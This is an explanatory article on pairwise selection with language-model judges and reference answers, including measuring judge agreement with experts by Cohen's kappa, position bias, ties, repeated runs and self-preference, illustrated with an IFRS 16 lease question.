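# Choosing between two answers with a language-model judge and a reference answer, and checking the judge against experts with Cohen's kappa

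## The procedure and the reasons for using it

In pairwise selection, a language-model judge decides which of two written answers to a question is better. The judge is usually a stronger model than the ones it assesses. It reads the question, a reference answer that serves as the standard of correctness, and the two competing answers, then picks one and gives its reasons. Both the competing answers and the models that wrote them are called candidates. To check how far the judge's choices can be trusted, researchers ask experts in the subject to make the same choices on a sample of the questions. They report the agreement between the judge and the experts as Cohen's kappa, a score where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

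The main reason to use a language-model judge is that experts are expensive. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the team collected 1,980 for every model tested, nine for each of 220 tasks. They also trained a grading model to imitate the experts. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. The grading model was faster and cheaper, but the team still recommends human experts.

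### One question from start to finish

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues worked with financial professionals to build BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with expert-written reference answers. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The task is to explain how the lease affects her financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

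An earlier question in the same conversation supplies the rule. For low-value assets, telephones among them, IFRS 16 lets a business charge the lease payments as an expense spread over the lease period, whenever the cash actually leaves. The expert's answer applies it:

- The payments total 21,000 over two years, or 10,500 a year.
- Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is 10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875.
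- Abigail has paid only 3,000 of that, so her accounts also need an accrued expense (a cost she has incurred but not yet paid) of 4,875.

The two candidate answers are invented for illustration. Candidate A is terse: "Low-value asset, so spread the cost. 21,000 / 24 = 875 a month. Nine months in 2023: expense 7,875, of which 4,875 accrued."

Candidate B is a full page long. It summarizes IFRS 16, explains correctly why telephones qualify, sets out the payments in a table and calculates the annual rental of 10,500. It then charges the whole 10,500 to 2023, accrues 7,500, and ends with sensible advice on disclosure. Although the working is tidy, the answer is wrong because the lease began in April.

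The judge receives the instructions, questions, reference answers and two candidates as one block of text, with a label at the start and end of each part. Krumdick and colleagues used a prompt that instructs the judge to consider only correctness, to treat the reference answer as always correct, and to compare both candidates with it before deciding. Other prompts add criteria such as completeness or clarity. The judge writes an explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

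A typical reply, invented here as an example, would be: "Both answers apply the low-value treatment. A's expense and accrual match the reference. B charges twelve months although the lease started on 1 April. A is more correct." Researchers commonly run the judge again with the two answers in the opposite order, and record a tie if the winner changes.

An accountant then takes the same question without seeing the judge's verdict, notices the missing three months and also picks A, which counts as one match. Krumdick and colleagues derived the expert's choice instead of asking for it directly. They had experts mark each answer separately as correct or incorrect, and then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Under their guidelines, an answer is incorrect if its final figure disagrees with the reference, however good the rest is. If a detail is missing, the expert uses judgment and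 leans towards "correct". The accountant would therefore mark B incorrect and very probably mark A correct.

Suppose the researchers do this for 100 questions, and the judge and the expert make the same choice on 88. Their raw agreement is 88 percent. The researchers then use the same choices to calculate kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance. The lease question counts as one of the 88 matches, and neither the size of B's error nor the judge's reasons affect the result.

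For example, *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on a system that writes literature surveys, reports a mean kappa of 0.65 between the judge and individual experts, and 0.70 between pairs of experts. The mean kappa between experts and a rater that chose at random was −0.0016, which is effectively zero.

### From word overlap to model judges

Before language models could judge answers, researchers mostly scored free-form text by counting the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002, measures how many of the short word sequences in a candidate also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from 2004, applies a similar count to summaries.

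On the lease question, an overlap score could easily rank candidate B first, wrongly, because B repeats much of the reference answer's vocabulary and its figure of 10,500. Candidate A reaches the right total using a monthly rate of 875, which doesn't appear in the reference, and BLEU also penalises answers shorter than the reference. When Krumdick and colleagues chose the answer with the higher BLEU score in each of their pairs, these choices agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.15.

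The present form of the procedure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Their MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics. Most have no single right answer, so there was no reference text to compare answers with using BLEU. Instead, they used GPT-4 as a judge and asked it either to compare two answers or to score one.

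At first this worked badly on mathematics, apparently because the candidate answers could mislead the judge. One question asked for the total cost of some books, which is 280 dollars. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. But when it judged candidate answers of 115 and 295, it wrote down the correct sum, 100 + 90 + 90, gave the result as 295 and declared the second candidate right.

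Zheng and colleagues measured the problem on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to answer the question itself before judging reduced this to 6. The team then had GPT-4 answer each question separately, without seeing the candidate answers, and pasted that answer into the judging prompt as a reference. This reduced the failures to 3. The prompt in the lease example derives directly from this reference-guided prompt, except that its reference comes from an expert instead of the judge.

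For the comparison with people, 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers. The first-turn results were as follows.

| Raw agreement on MT-Bench, 2023 | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| Two raters choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

The paper's well-known headline figure of over 80 percent agreement comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. Excluding them makes the task easier. It cut the votes behind the GPT-4 figure from 1,343 to 859, and the removed votes were presumably the close calls.

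These numbers describe the models and chatbots of 2023, but *MindTailor* (2026), on a system for personalised emotional support, still compares its judges' agreement with the 63 and 81 percent between humans. That seems a weak comparison, because how often two people agree depends heavily on how far apart the answers are. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent as the gap between the two models widened.

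### Comparing two answers or grading one

In single grading, the judge sees one candidate and returns a score, or a verdict of correct or incorrect. On the lease question this would give the same result as pairwise selection, since A is correct and B is not. The methods differ when both candidates are wrong. If A were replaced with another invented answer that books only the 3,000 Abigail paid in 2023, single grading could reject both candidates. Pairwise selection would still produce a winner, or at best a tie, and the winner would be a wrong answer that looked better than the other.

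Single grading needs fewer judge runs than pairwise comparison when there are many models. It takes one run per model and question, whereas in pairwise comparison the judge has to compare every pair of models on every question, and six models make 15 pairs while fifty make 1,225. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that single grading may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

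A pairwise choice can also come from two single grades. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, score each answer separately. The answer with the higher score then counts as preferred, as *JudgeBench* (2024) describes.

### A standard or an opponent

The financial professionals behind BFF-Bench wrote the lease question's reference answer as a standard for judging both candidates, so neither can beat it. Some studies instead use an expert's work as one of the two candidates. Patwardhan and colleagues showed their graders a model's work and a professional's work on the same task, without labels, and asked which was better. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model they tested in 2025, won or tied in 47.6 percent of cases. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a judge model for the same kind of comparison and counts a win or a tie as success. In a small check, its judge agreed with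 human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

The opposing answer doesn't have to come from an expert. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult chatbot prompts, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) explains that the Arena-Hard judge compares each model's answer with one from a version of GPT-4. This GPT-4 answer is the same for every model and doesn't have to be correct. The judge also writes its own answer first to use as a reference, so each comparison includes both a reference answer and an opposing answer.

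If the judge instead had to choose between candidate B and the expert's lease answer, with no reference answer to check them against, it would have to work out for itself that only nine months of the lease fall in 2023. A win for B would then mean only that the judge preferred B to the expert's answer.

### What the selections are for, and what a mistake costs

One use is ranking AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a test of 220 professional tasks in which a panel of judge models compares outputs in pairs. The firm converts the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings.

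A single wrong verdict hardly affects the comparison, but a consistent bias toward one model can reverse the result. Suppose model X gives the better answer on 60 percent of questions and model Y on the rest. A judge that errs at random on one question in ten will pick X on 58 percent of questions, so X still wins. If the judge instead errs only when Y's answer is polished and X's is plain, and this flips one in five of X's wins, X falls to 48 percent and loses to Y.

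Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons strongly agree with rankings by accuracy, at least where known correct answers make it possible to check. This is some evidence that pairwise comparisons can rank models reliably, but much weaker evidence that any single verdict is correct.

Each verdict matters when a system writes several answers and a judge chooses which one the user gets, because mistakes don't average out. Patwardhan and colleagues used a judge this way in one of their experiments, with four attempts at each task and GPT-5 as the judge. If the judge picks B, Abigail's accounts overstate her expense by 2,625 dollars, and the user never gets the correct answer, which the system had already written. The judge also usually has no reference answer in this role, because anyone who had the expert's answer would deliver that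 instead. A kappa from a test with reference answers may therefore overstate how well the judge agrees with experts in this role.

Developers also use verdicts as training data, a use that *FairJudge* (2026) mentions alongside evaluation. They store each verdict as a question with a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and train a model to write more like the preferred ones. A verdict for B therefore trains the model slightly towards confident, well-formatted answers with the wrong total. One such record among thousands probably has little effect, and random mistakes mainly weaken the training signal. But if the judge regularly prefers polished answers to correct ones, the trained model can learn the same preference and apply it to questions that no judge or expert has checked. Correcting the records afterwards does not fix that model, and the developer would have to train it again.

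## How the judge compares two answers: order, ties and repeated runs

The order in which a judge reads two answers can change its verdict, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, once in each order. For the lease question, the procedure has five steps:

1. Build the judge's prompt with candidate A before candidate B.
2. Run the judge and extract its verdict, which is "first", "second" or "tie".
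3. Build the same prompt with B before A, and run the judge again.
4. Translate both verdicts from positions back into candidates.
5. If both runs name the same candidate, record it as the winner. Otherwise record a tie.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as the baseline for its own method. Under this baseline, the result is a tie whenever the two outcomes differ, including when an answer wins in one order and ties in the other.

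Extracting the verdict sometimes fails. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which about 24 percent of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict because they hit the length limit first. Ayyagari blames a repetition loop, probably caused by the experiment's very small reasoning budget. Requiring a structured reply with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the failures.

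Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. It picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so the rule records a tie on every question. Neither candidate wins because of the judge's bias, but the ties give no information about the answers.

Guessing is harder to catch, because a judge that picks at random names the same candidate in both runs half the time. Over 100 questions, it produces about 50 ties and 25 wins for each candidate, so two matching runs are only weak evidence that the judge detected a real difference.

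### Measuring order effects and repeatability

Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of runs that the first answer wins:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Each candidate comes first once, so a judge unaffected by order should give the first answer half of the wins. The measure ranges from 0 to 0.5.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order changes. It can reveal effects that position bias misses. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on ten pairs and whichever comes second on ten others, its position bias is 0, but its verdict still flips on 20 pairs.

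Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts when everything, including the order of the answers, stays the same. The table shows how four imaginary judges would do on 100 pairs in which candidate A is always better.

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Same verdict when run again | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 wins for A |
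| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100 ties |
| Picks the better answer on 80 pairs and the first answer on 20 | 0.1 | 20% | 100% | 80 wins for A, 20 ties |
| Guesses | about 0 | about 50% | about 50% | about 25 wins each, 50 ties |

### Results for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured all three properties in a study that also compares raw agreement with kappa. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models in March and April 2026, using three benchmarks:

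- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had also judged.
- JudgeBench, with 350 harder pairs, in areas such as mathematics and coding, where the labels reflect objective correctness.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

They measured position bias on MT-Bench only. They ran 17 of the judges three to five times per item on MT-Bench and JudgeBench to measure flip rates and test-retest reliability. Their test-retest score is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. A score of 1 means every run agreed.

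Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could and minimized it elsewhere. This made the judges easier to compare, but the models might do better or worse with reasoning on. The team also used only one prompt template, so the study can't show how adding a reference answer would change the results.

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Newer and larger models generally had less bias, but there were exceptions. The researchers had predicted a bias below 0.05 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, but measured 0.083 and 0.094. Models from the same family also differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, over sixty times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

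| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
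| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Mean of 17 judges | – | 9.9% | 17.3% | 0.944 |

On average, judges flipped more often on the harder items, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped even less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Under the two-run rule every flip becomes a tie, so flips alone would leave 38 percent of GPT-4o-mini's JudgeBench pairs undecided.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest test-retest scores and also the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. A fixed habit of favouring one position is highly repeatable, so a high test-retest score doesn't show that a judge is responding to what the answers say.

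The exact size of the bias is less certain. If a judge never returned ties, its position bias could be at most half its flip rate, because only flipped pairs move the first answer's share away from 0.5. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit would be about 0.095, but the published figure is about twice that. The published figures for four of the other six judges in the table also exceed their limits.

Ties may be the reason, since MT-Bench allows them. If a judge returns ties in 20 percent of runs and splits the rest evenly, the first answer wins only 40 percent of runs. That would look like a bias of 0.1 even though the judge favours neither position.

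The flip rate avoids this problem, and Qwen 3 8B has the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. The evidence against Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker, because five of the 17 judges flipped more often than it did.

Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, whereas studies from around 2023 found much larger effects. The team warns that it used one prompt and one measure of length, and doesn't claim that the bias has disappeared for other instructions or tasks. A correlation near zero could also hide a preference for long answers on some questions and short ones on others.

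### How many runs a stable verdict needs

The judges in that study ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Even at this setting, identical prompts sometimes produce different verdicts.

Ayyagari had four judges repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0, with the two answers always in the same order. On Arena-Hard, any two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9 percent of comparisons. The verdict varied across the ten runs on only about one in eight comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed roughly 40 percent of the time, which is close to what an 8–2 split would produce.

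The rate on Arena-Hard was 0.13 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and about 5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects small rounding differences that arise when servers process many requests together, but did not test this.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the variation mostly averaged out, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed between runs. But some ties under the two-run rule come from random variation rather than answer order. For a judge like Claude Opus 4.6, with a flip rate of 3.8 percent, random variation could account for much of that rate.

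One remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. To estimate how many runs this needs, Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare a pair of good answers to each of 29 questions. Each model judged every pair 50 times, in random order and at temperature 1, which allows more variation. Yagubyan then checked how often fewer runs gave the same majority verdict as all 50.

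| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a clear majority | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a less clear majority | 15 | more than 50 |

A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time. The cutoff between the two groups of questions is an average of 10 percent of runs disagreeing with the majority.

If the runs are independent, probability explains the large difference between the groups. When a judge picks one answer in 90 percent of runs, the majority of three runs picks that answer 97 percent of the time. When it picks the answer in 55 percent of runs, the majority of 11 runs picks it 63 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 270 runs. For such a pair, recording a tie is probably more useful than continuing to run the judge.

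Eleven runs is not a general rule. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs close in quality. At temperature 0, the share of runs whose verdict differed from the majority fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A stable majority can also be wrong. If a judge always picks the first answer, 50 runs in the same order will be unanimous, so it makes sense to split repeated runs equally between the two orders.

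### When choices and scores disagree

Yagubyan also had both models score each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. In direct comparisons, where ties were allowed, the models still usually picked a winner.

Yagubyan concludes that pairwise choices can make a small or nonexistent difference look clear. Reading two answers side by side may instead reveal small differences that separate scores miss, as Zheng and colleagues suggested. No people judged the same pairs, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

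Wang and colleagues found similar conflicts on a larger set of questions. With GPT-4o as the judge and a five-point scale, scores and pairwise choices conflicted on 28 percent of pairs. These include pairs where both answers got the same score but one won the pairwise comparison, which is bound to happen with only five possible scores. But a method with much finer scores still left conflicts on 23 percent of pairs, so the coarse scale explains only a small part of the problem.

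### What ties can hide

A recorded tie may mean that the judge rated the answers equally good, that its verdict changed with their order, or that its verdict varied at random between runs. The record usually doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the answers were both correct or both wrong.

The judge's instructions can also produce ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied prompts that tell judges to ignore citations, source labels and similar decoration. In one set of close pairs, GPT-5.5 picked the slightly worse answer 50.5 percent of the time when that answer had citations, and stricter instructions reduced that rate to zero.

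The stricter instructions also led judges to return more ties, and Zhao and colleagues argue that whether a tie is a good verdict depends on the pair:

- If the answers have the same content and differ only in decoration, a tie is correct.
- If the difference is so slight that people mostly call it a tie too, a tie is a reasonable expression of uncertainty.
- If people clearly prefer one answer, a tie loses a real difference in quality.

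To measure this loss, the team built 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct but one answer left out or weakened a step in its evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79 percent, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest prompt, their rates fell to between 11 and 15 percent, and GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer in only 2 percent of runs.

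The strictest prompt explicitly required ties, so its results are not very surprising. The correctness-first prompt is more worrying because it resembles instructions that people use, including the prompt from Krumdick and colleagues in the lease example. Of the pairs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called ties with this prompt, people had called only 12 percent ties, hardly more than the 9 percent they had called ties overall.

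The judges were still right at least 93 percent of the time on pairs with only one correct answer, so a test on clearly right and wrong answers would not reveal this problem.

Zhao and colleagues split the task into two runs, which let the judges detect most of the differences they had missed. The first run removes the decoration and lists each answer's conclusion, evidence and gaps, and the second compares the lists. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of cases. This method costs five to six times as much as a single run, and part of the judging happens in the first run, because it lists what is missing.

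Wang and colleagues resolve ties caused by order with less computation, by adding up the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 90 percent when A comes first and 45 percent when B does, with the rest going to B. The two-run rule records a tie, but the totals are 1.35 for A and 0.65 for B, so A wins.

With GPT-4o, the share of verdicts that matched the human-checked labels rose from 78.7 to 81.5 percent. Part of that gain is automatic, because a tie counts as an error whenever one answer is labeled the winner, and replacing it with a random guess would sometimes give the right verdict. Many providers also don't give users access to these probabilities.

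### When both answers are right or both are wrong

Swapping the order doesn't help when the judge reacts to a feature of the answer itself, because the feature moves with the answer. The judge then picks the same answer in both runs, which counts as a win under the rule.

Remeli and Hardt found that echo, their term for text a model keeps repeating after its final answer, is such a feature. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge 500 pairs of answers from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, without a reference answer. They then added echo to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times.

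Adding echo to one answer, without changing its conclusion, had a large effect when both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge originally preferred answer A in 65 percent of cases. Adding echo to A lowered this to 29 percent, and adding it to B instead raised it to 81 percent.

When only one answer was right, the effect of echo was much smaller and may have been zero. The difference between adding echo to A and adding it to B was 7 percentage points against the echoing answer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 points against it to 6 points in its favour. The judge therefore seems to rely mainly on correctness when only one answer is right, although the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect of echo.

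In almost 60 percent of the study's comparisons, the two answers did not differ in correctness. In nearly half of such pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, exactly one answer contained echo. Penalising pointless repetition is reasonable if both answers are correct and the question is which one reads better. If both are wrong, making the same choice in two runs makes that choice look more reliable than it is.

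### Three or more candidates

With three or more candidates, pairwise choices can form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There is then no overall winner, and in a knockout contest the result depends on which pair the judge compares first.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared summaries for coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 percent of the groups of three formed a cycle. But eight summaries make 56 such groups, so a low rate can still affect many documents. Between 33 and 67 percent of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion.

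Cycles are more likely when candidates are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports this pattern for GPT-4 Turbo, and more inconsistency overall for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ties create a related problem, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Wang and colleagues found that most inconsistencies in their data involved ties. Such inconsistencies may be harmless, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

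A simple remedy is to compare every pair of candidates and choose the one with the most wins. Gupta and Kumar also tried to remove cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the resulting rankings were not consistently closer to human rankings than those produced by counting wins.

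## The reference answer and the judge's own knowledge

A judge can also pick the wrong answer consistently because it gets the question wrong itself. On the lease question, a judge without a reference answer might overlook the April start date, as candidate B did, arrive at 10,500 and pick B.

Researchers usually want a judge that is stronger than the candidates. "Stronger" can mean that the judge scores higher across many benchmarks, or that it can answer the particular question it is judging. A judge with higher scores may still get that question wrong.

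### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues designed their study to separate these cases. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench to the 160 finance questions of BFF-Bench, and had six models answer all 200. They then collected three labels for each of the 1,200 answers: correct, incorrect or not sure. The financial professionals behind BFF-Bench labelled the finance answers, and the researchers helped label the MT-Bench answers.

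All three labels matched on 54 percent of the answers. The team dropped the 14 percent with no majority for either "correct" or "incorrect" and built 604 pairs from the rest.

Five of the six models then judged the pairs with no reference answer, with a reference they had written themselves, and with a human-written reference. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the team could calculate kappa separately for the questions each judge had got right and those it had got wrong.

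| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
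| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o agreed with the experts far less on questions it couldn't answer than on those it could. Its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer was 0.30. If there are no ties and each position is correct equally often, that means it chose the same answer as the experts about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The human reference raised this to roughly 92 percent.

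A judge's own reference answer helped only when it was correct. On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, none of the five judges benefited from using their own answers as references. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.1. This limits the remedy Zheng and colleagues used for mathematics, because a judge's own answer can't supply knowledge the judge lacks.

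An overall kappa can hide this split. If a judge like GPT-4o can answer 70 percent of the questions, its two results without a reference average about 0.64, which looks respectable. But its mistakes would be concentrated in the hardest questions, and a ranking of strong models depends heavily on those because strong models all get the easy ones right.

The study has some limits. Every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, which makes judging easier than it is in practice. The experts also saw the reference and were told to treat it as correct, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from reading the same text. All five judges date from 2024. GPT-4o answered 68 percent of the finance questions correctly, and a current model would probably answer more of them correctly. The low figures would then apply to fewer of these questions, but the same problem would return on harder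 ones.

### Judging by solving

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain simply why a judge needs to be able to answer the question. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and checks whether the candidate's answer matches it. They apply this to grading single answers, but it also applies to a pair with one right and one wrong answer. The judge would pick the candidate that matches its own answer, and guess if neither does.

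Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge's answer matches the right candidate with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, it matches the wrong candidate with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Adding half of the remaining cases, where it guesses, gives:

P(picks the right candidate) = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

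A judge that answers 25 percent of four-option questions correctly, which is chance level, picks the right candidate 50 percent of the time. A judge that answers 60 percent correctly picks it 73 percent of the time. For free-text questions, where two wrong answers are rarely the same, the formula becomes (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

Real judges can do worse than this, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Charging a full year's rent is an easy mistake to make on the lease question, so the judge may well make the same one as candidate B. If a judge is right 40 percent of the time and makes the same mistake as the wrong candidate another 40 percent of the time, it does no better than guessing.

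Chen and colleagues tested the formula with Claude Sonnet as the judge. They measured how often a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

| Questions | Judge's own accuracy | Limit from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), 4 options | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

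A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, varied widely between tasks. It answered 73 percent of the GPQA questions correctly and scored 0.76 as a judge there. On the mathematics questions, it answered 8 percent correctly, mostly because it ran out of space before reaching an answer, and scored 0.31 as a judge. The samples are small, with 198 to 360 judged answers per task in the main experiment. One weaker judge, Claude Haiku, also exceeded its limit on GPQA, possibly because the GPQA figures compare answers to different questions, which tends to inflate them.

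The formula can also underestimate a judge, because a judge can sometimes spot a mistake without solving the problem. A sum may not add up, or a result may have the wrong units. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model. These cases may explain why GPT-4o still had a kappa of 0.30 on questions it had got wrong, where the formula for free text would predict about zero. Another possible reason is that a model that fails a question once may solve it on another attempt.

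Published benchmark scores are a poor guide to c. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84 percent when they counted only finished answers, and 62.6 percent when they counted unfinished answers as wrong. It's safer to have a prospective judge answer a sample of the actual questions, and to count unfinished answers as failures.

### What makes a reference useful

A correct reference can matter more than the choice of judge. In Krumdick and colleagues' single-grading test, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 when given human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them on the same answers.

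Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar pattern when the missing material was a source document. They used three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a benchmark where judges check claims against documents, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty claims and its accuracy on sound ones. Chance is 0.5. The lowest score with the document was 0.775, higher than the best score without it, 0.587.

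The reference doesn't have to come from a person. Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, combining the results of all five judges.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
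| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

With margins of error of 0.06 to 0.08, the gap between the first two rows is uncertain. The team concludes that checking model-written references is enough. This could save a lot of work, since each BFF-Bench question and reference took about an hour to write and verify. However, the comparison includes only questions that GPT-4o could answer. An expert still has to write the reference for questions that no available model can answer, which are the ones where judges need a reference most.

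The wrong references kept the style of the originals but contained an error that changed the final answer. They made judges reject many correct answers. References from unrelated questions did not, presumably because the judges could identify them as irrelevant.

Such errors are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, all written by GPT-4, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference drops a minus sign and gives 0, so a judge that follows it will reject every correct answer.

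Expert-written references can contain mistakes too. One reference in BFF-Bench uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99, but the question gives $550,750,000. This mistake doesn't change the final answer of 34.53 percent.

### Leniency towards its own answers

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other incorrect answers. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or used one they had written themselves, and a human-written reference narrowed it.

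The same mistake made in both roles is a simpler explanation for this than favouritism. A model that fails to account for the April start date will write 10,500 as a candidate and accept 10,500 as a judge. It would accept that figure from any other model too, so it doesn't need to recognise its own writing.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a test to separate the two explanations. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and measured how strongly the judge preferred it. They then replaced it with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the opposing answer, and measured the preference again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

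Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6 percent on one set of general instructions, but only 4.9 percentage points of this remained after the comparison. Some favouritism seems to be real, since 22.9 of Gemma 2 9B's 43.5 points remained.

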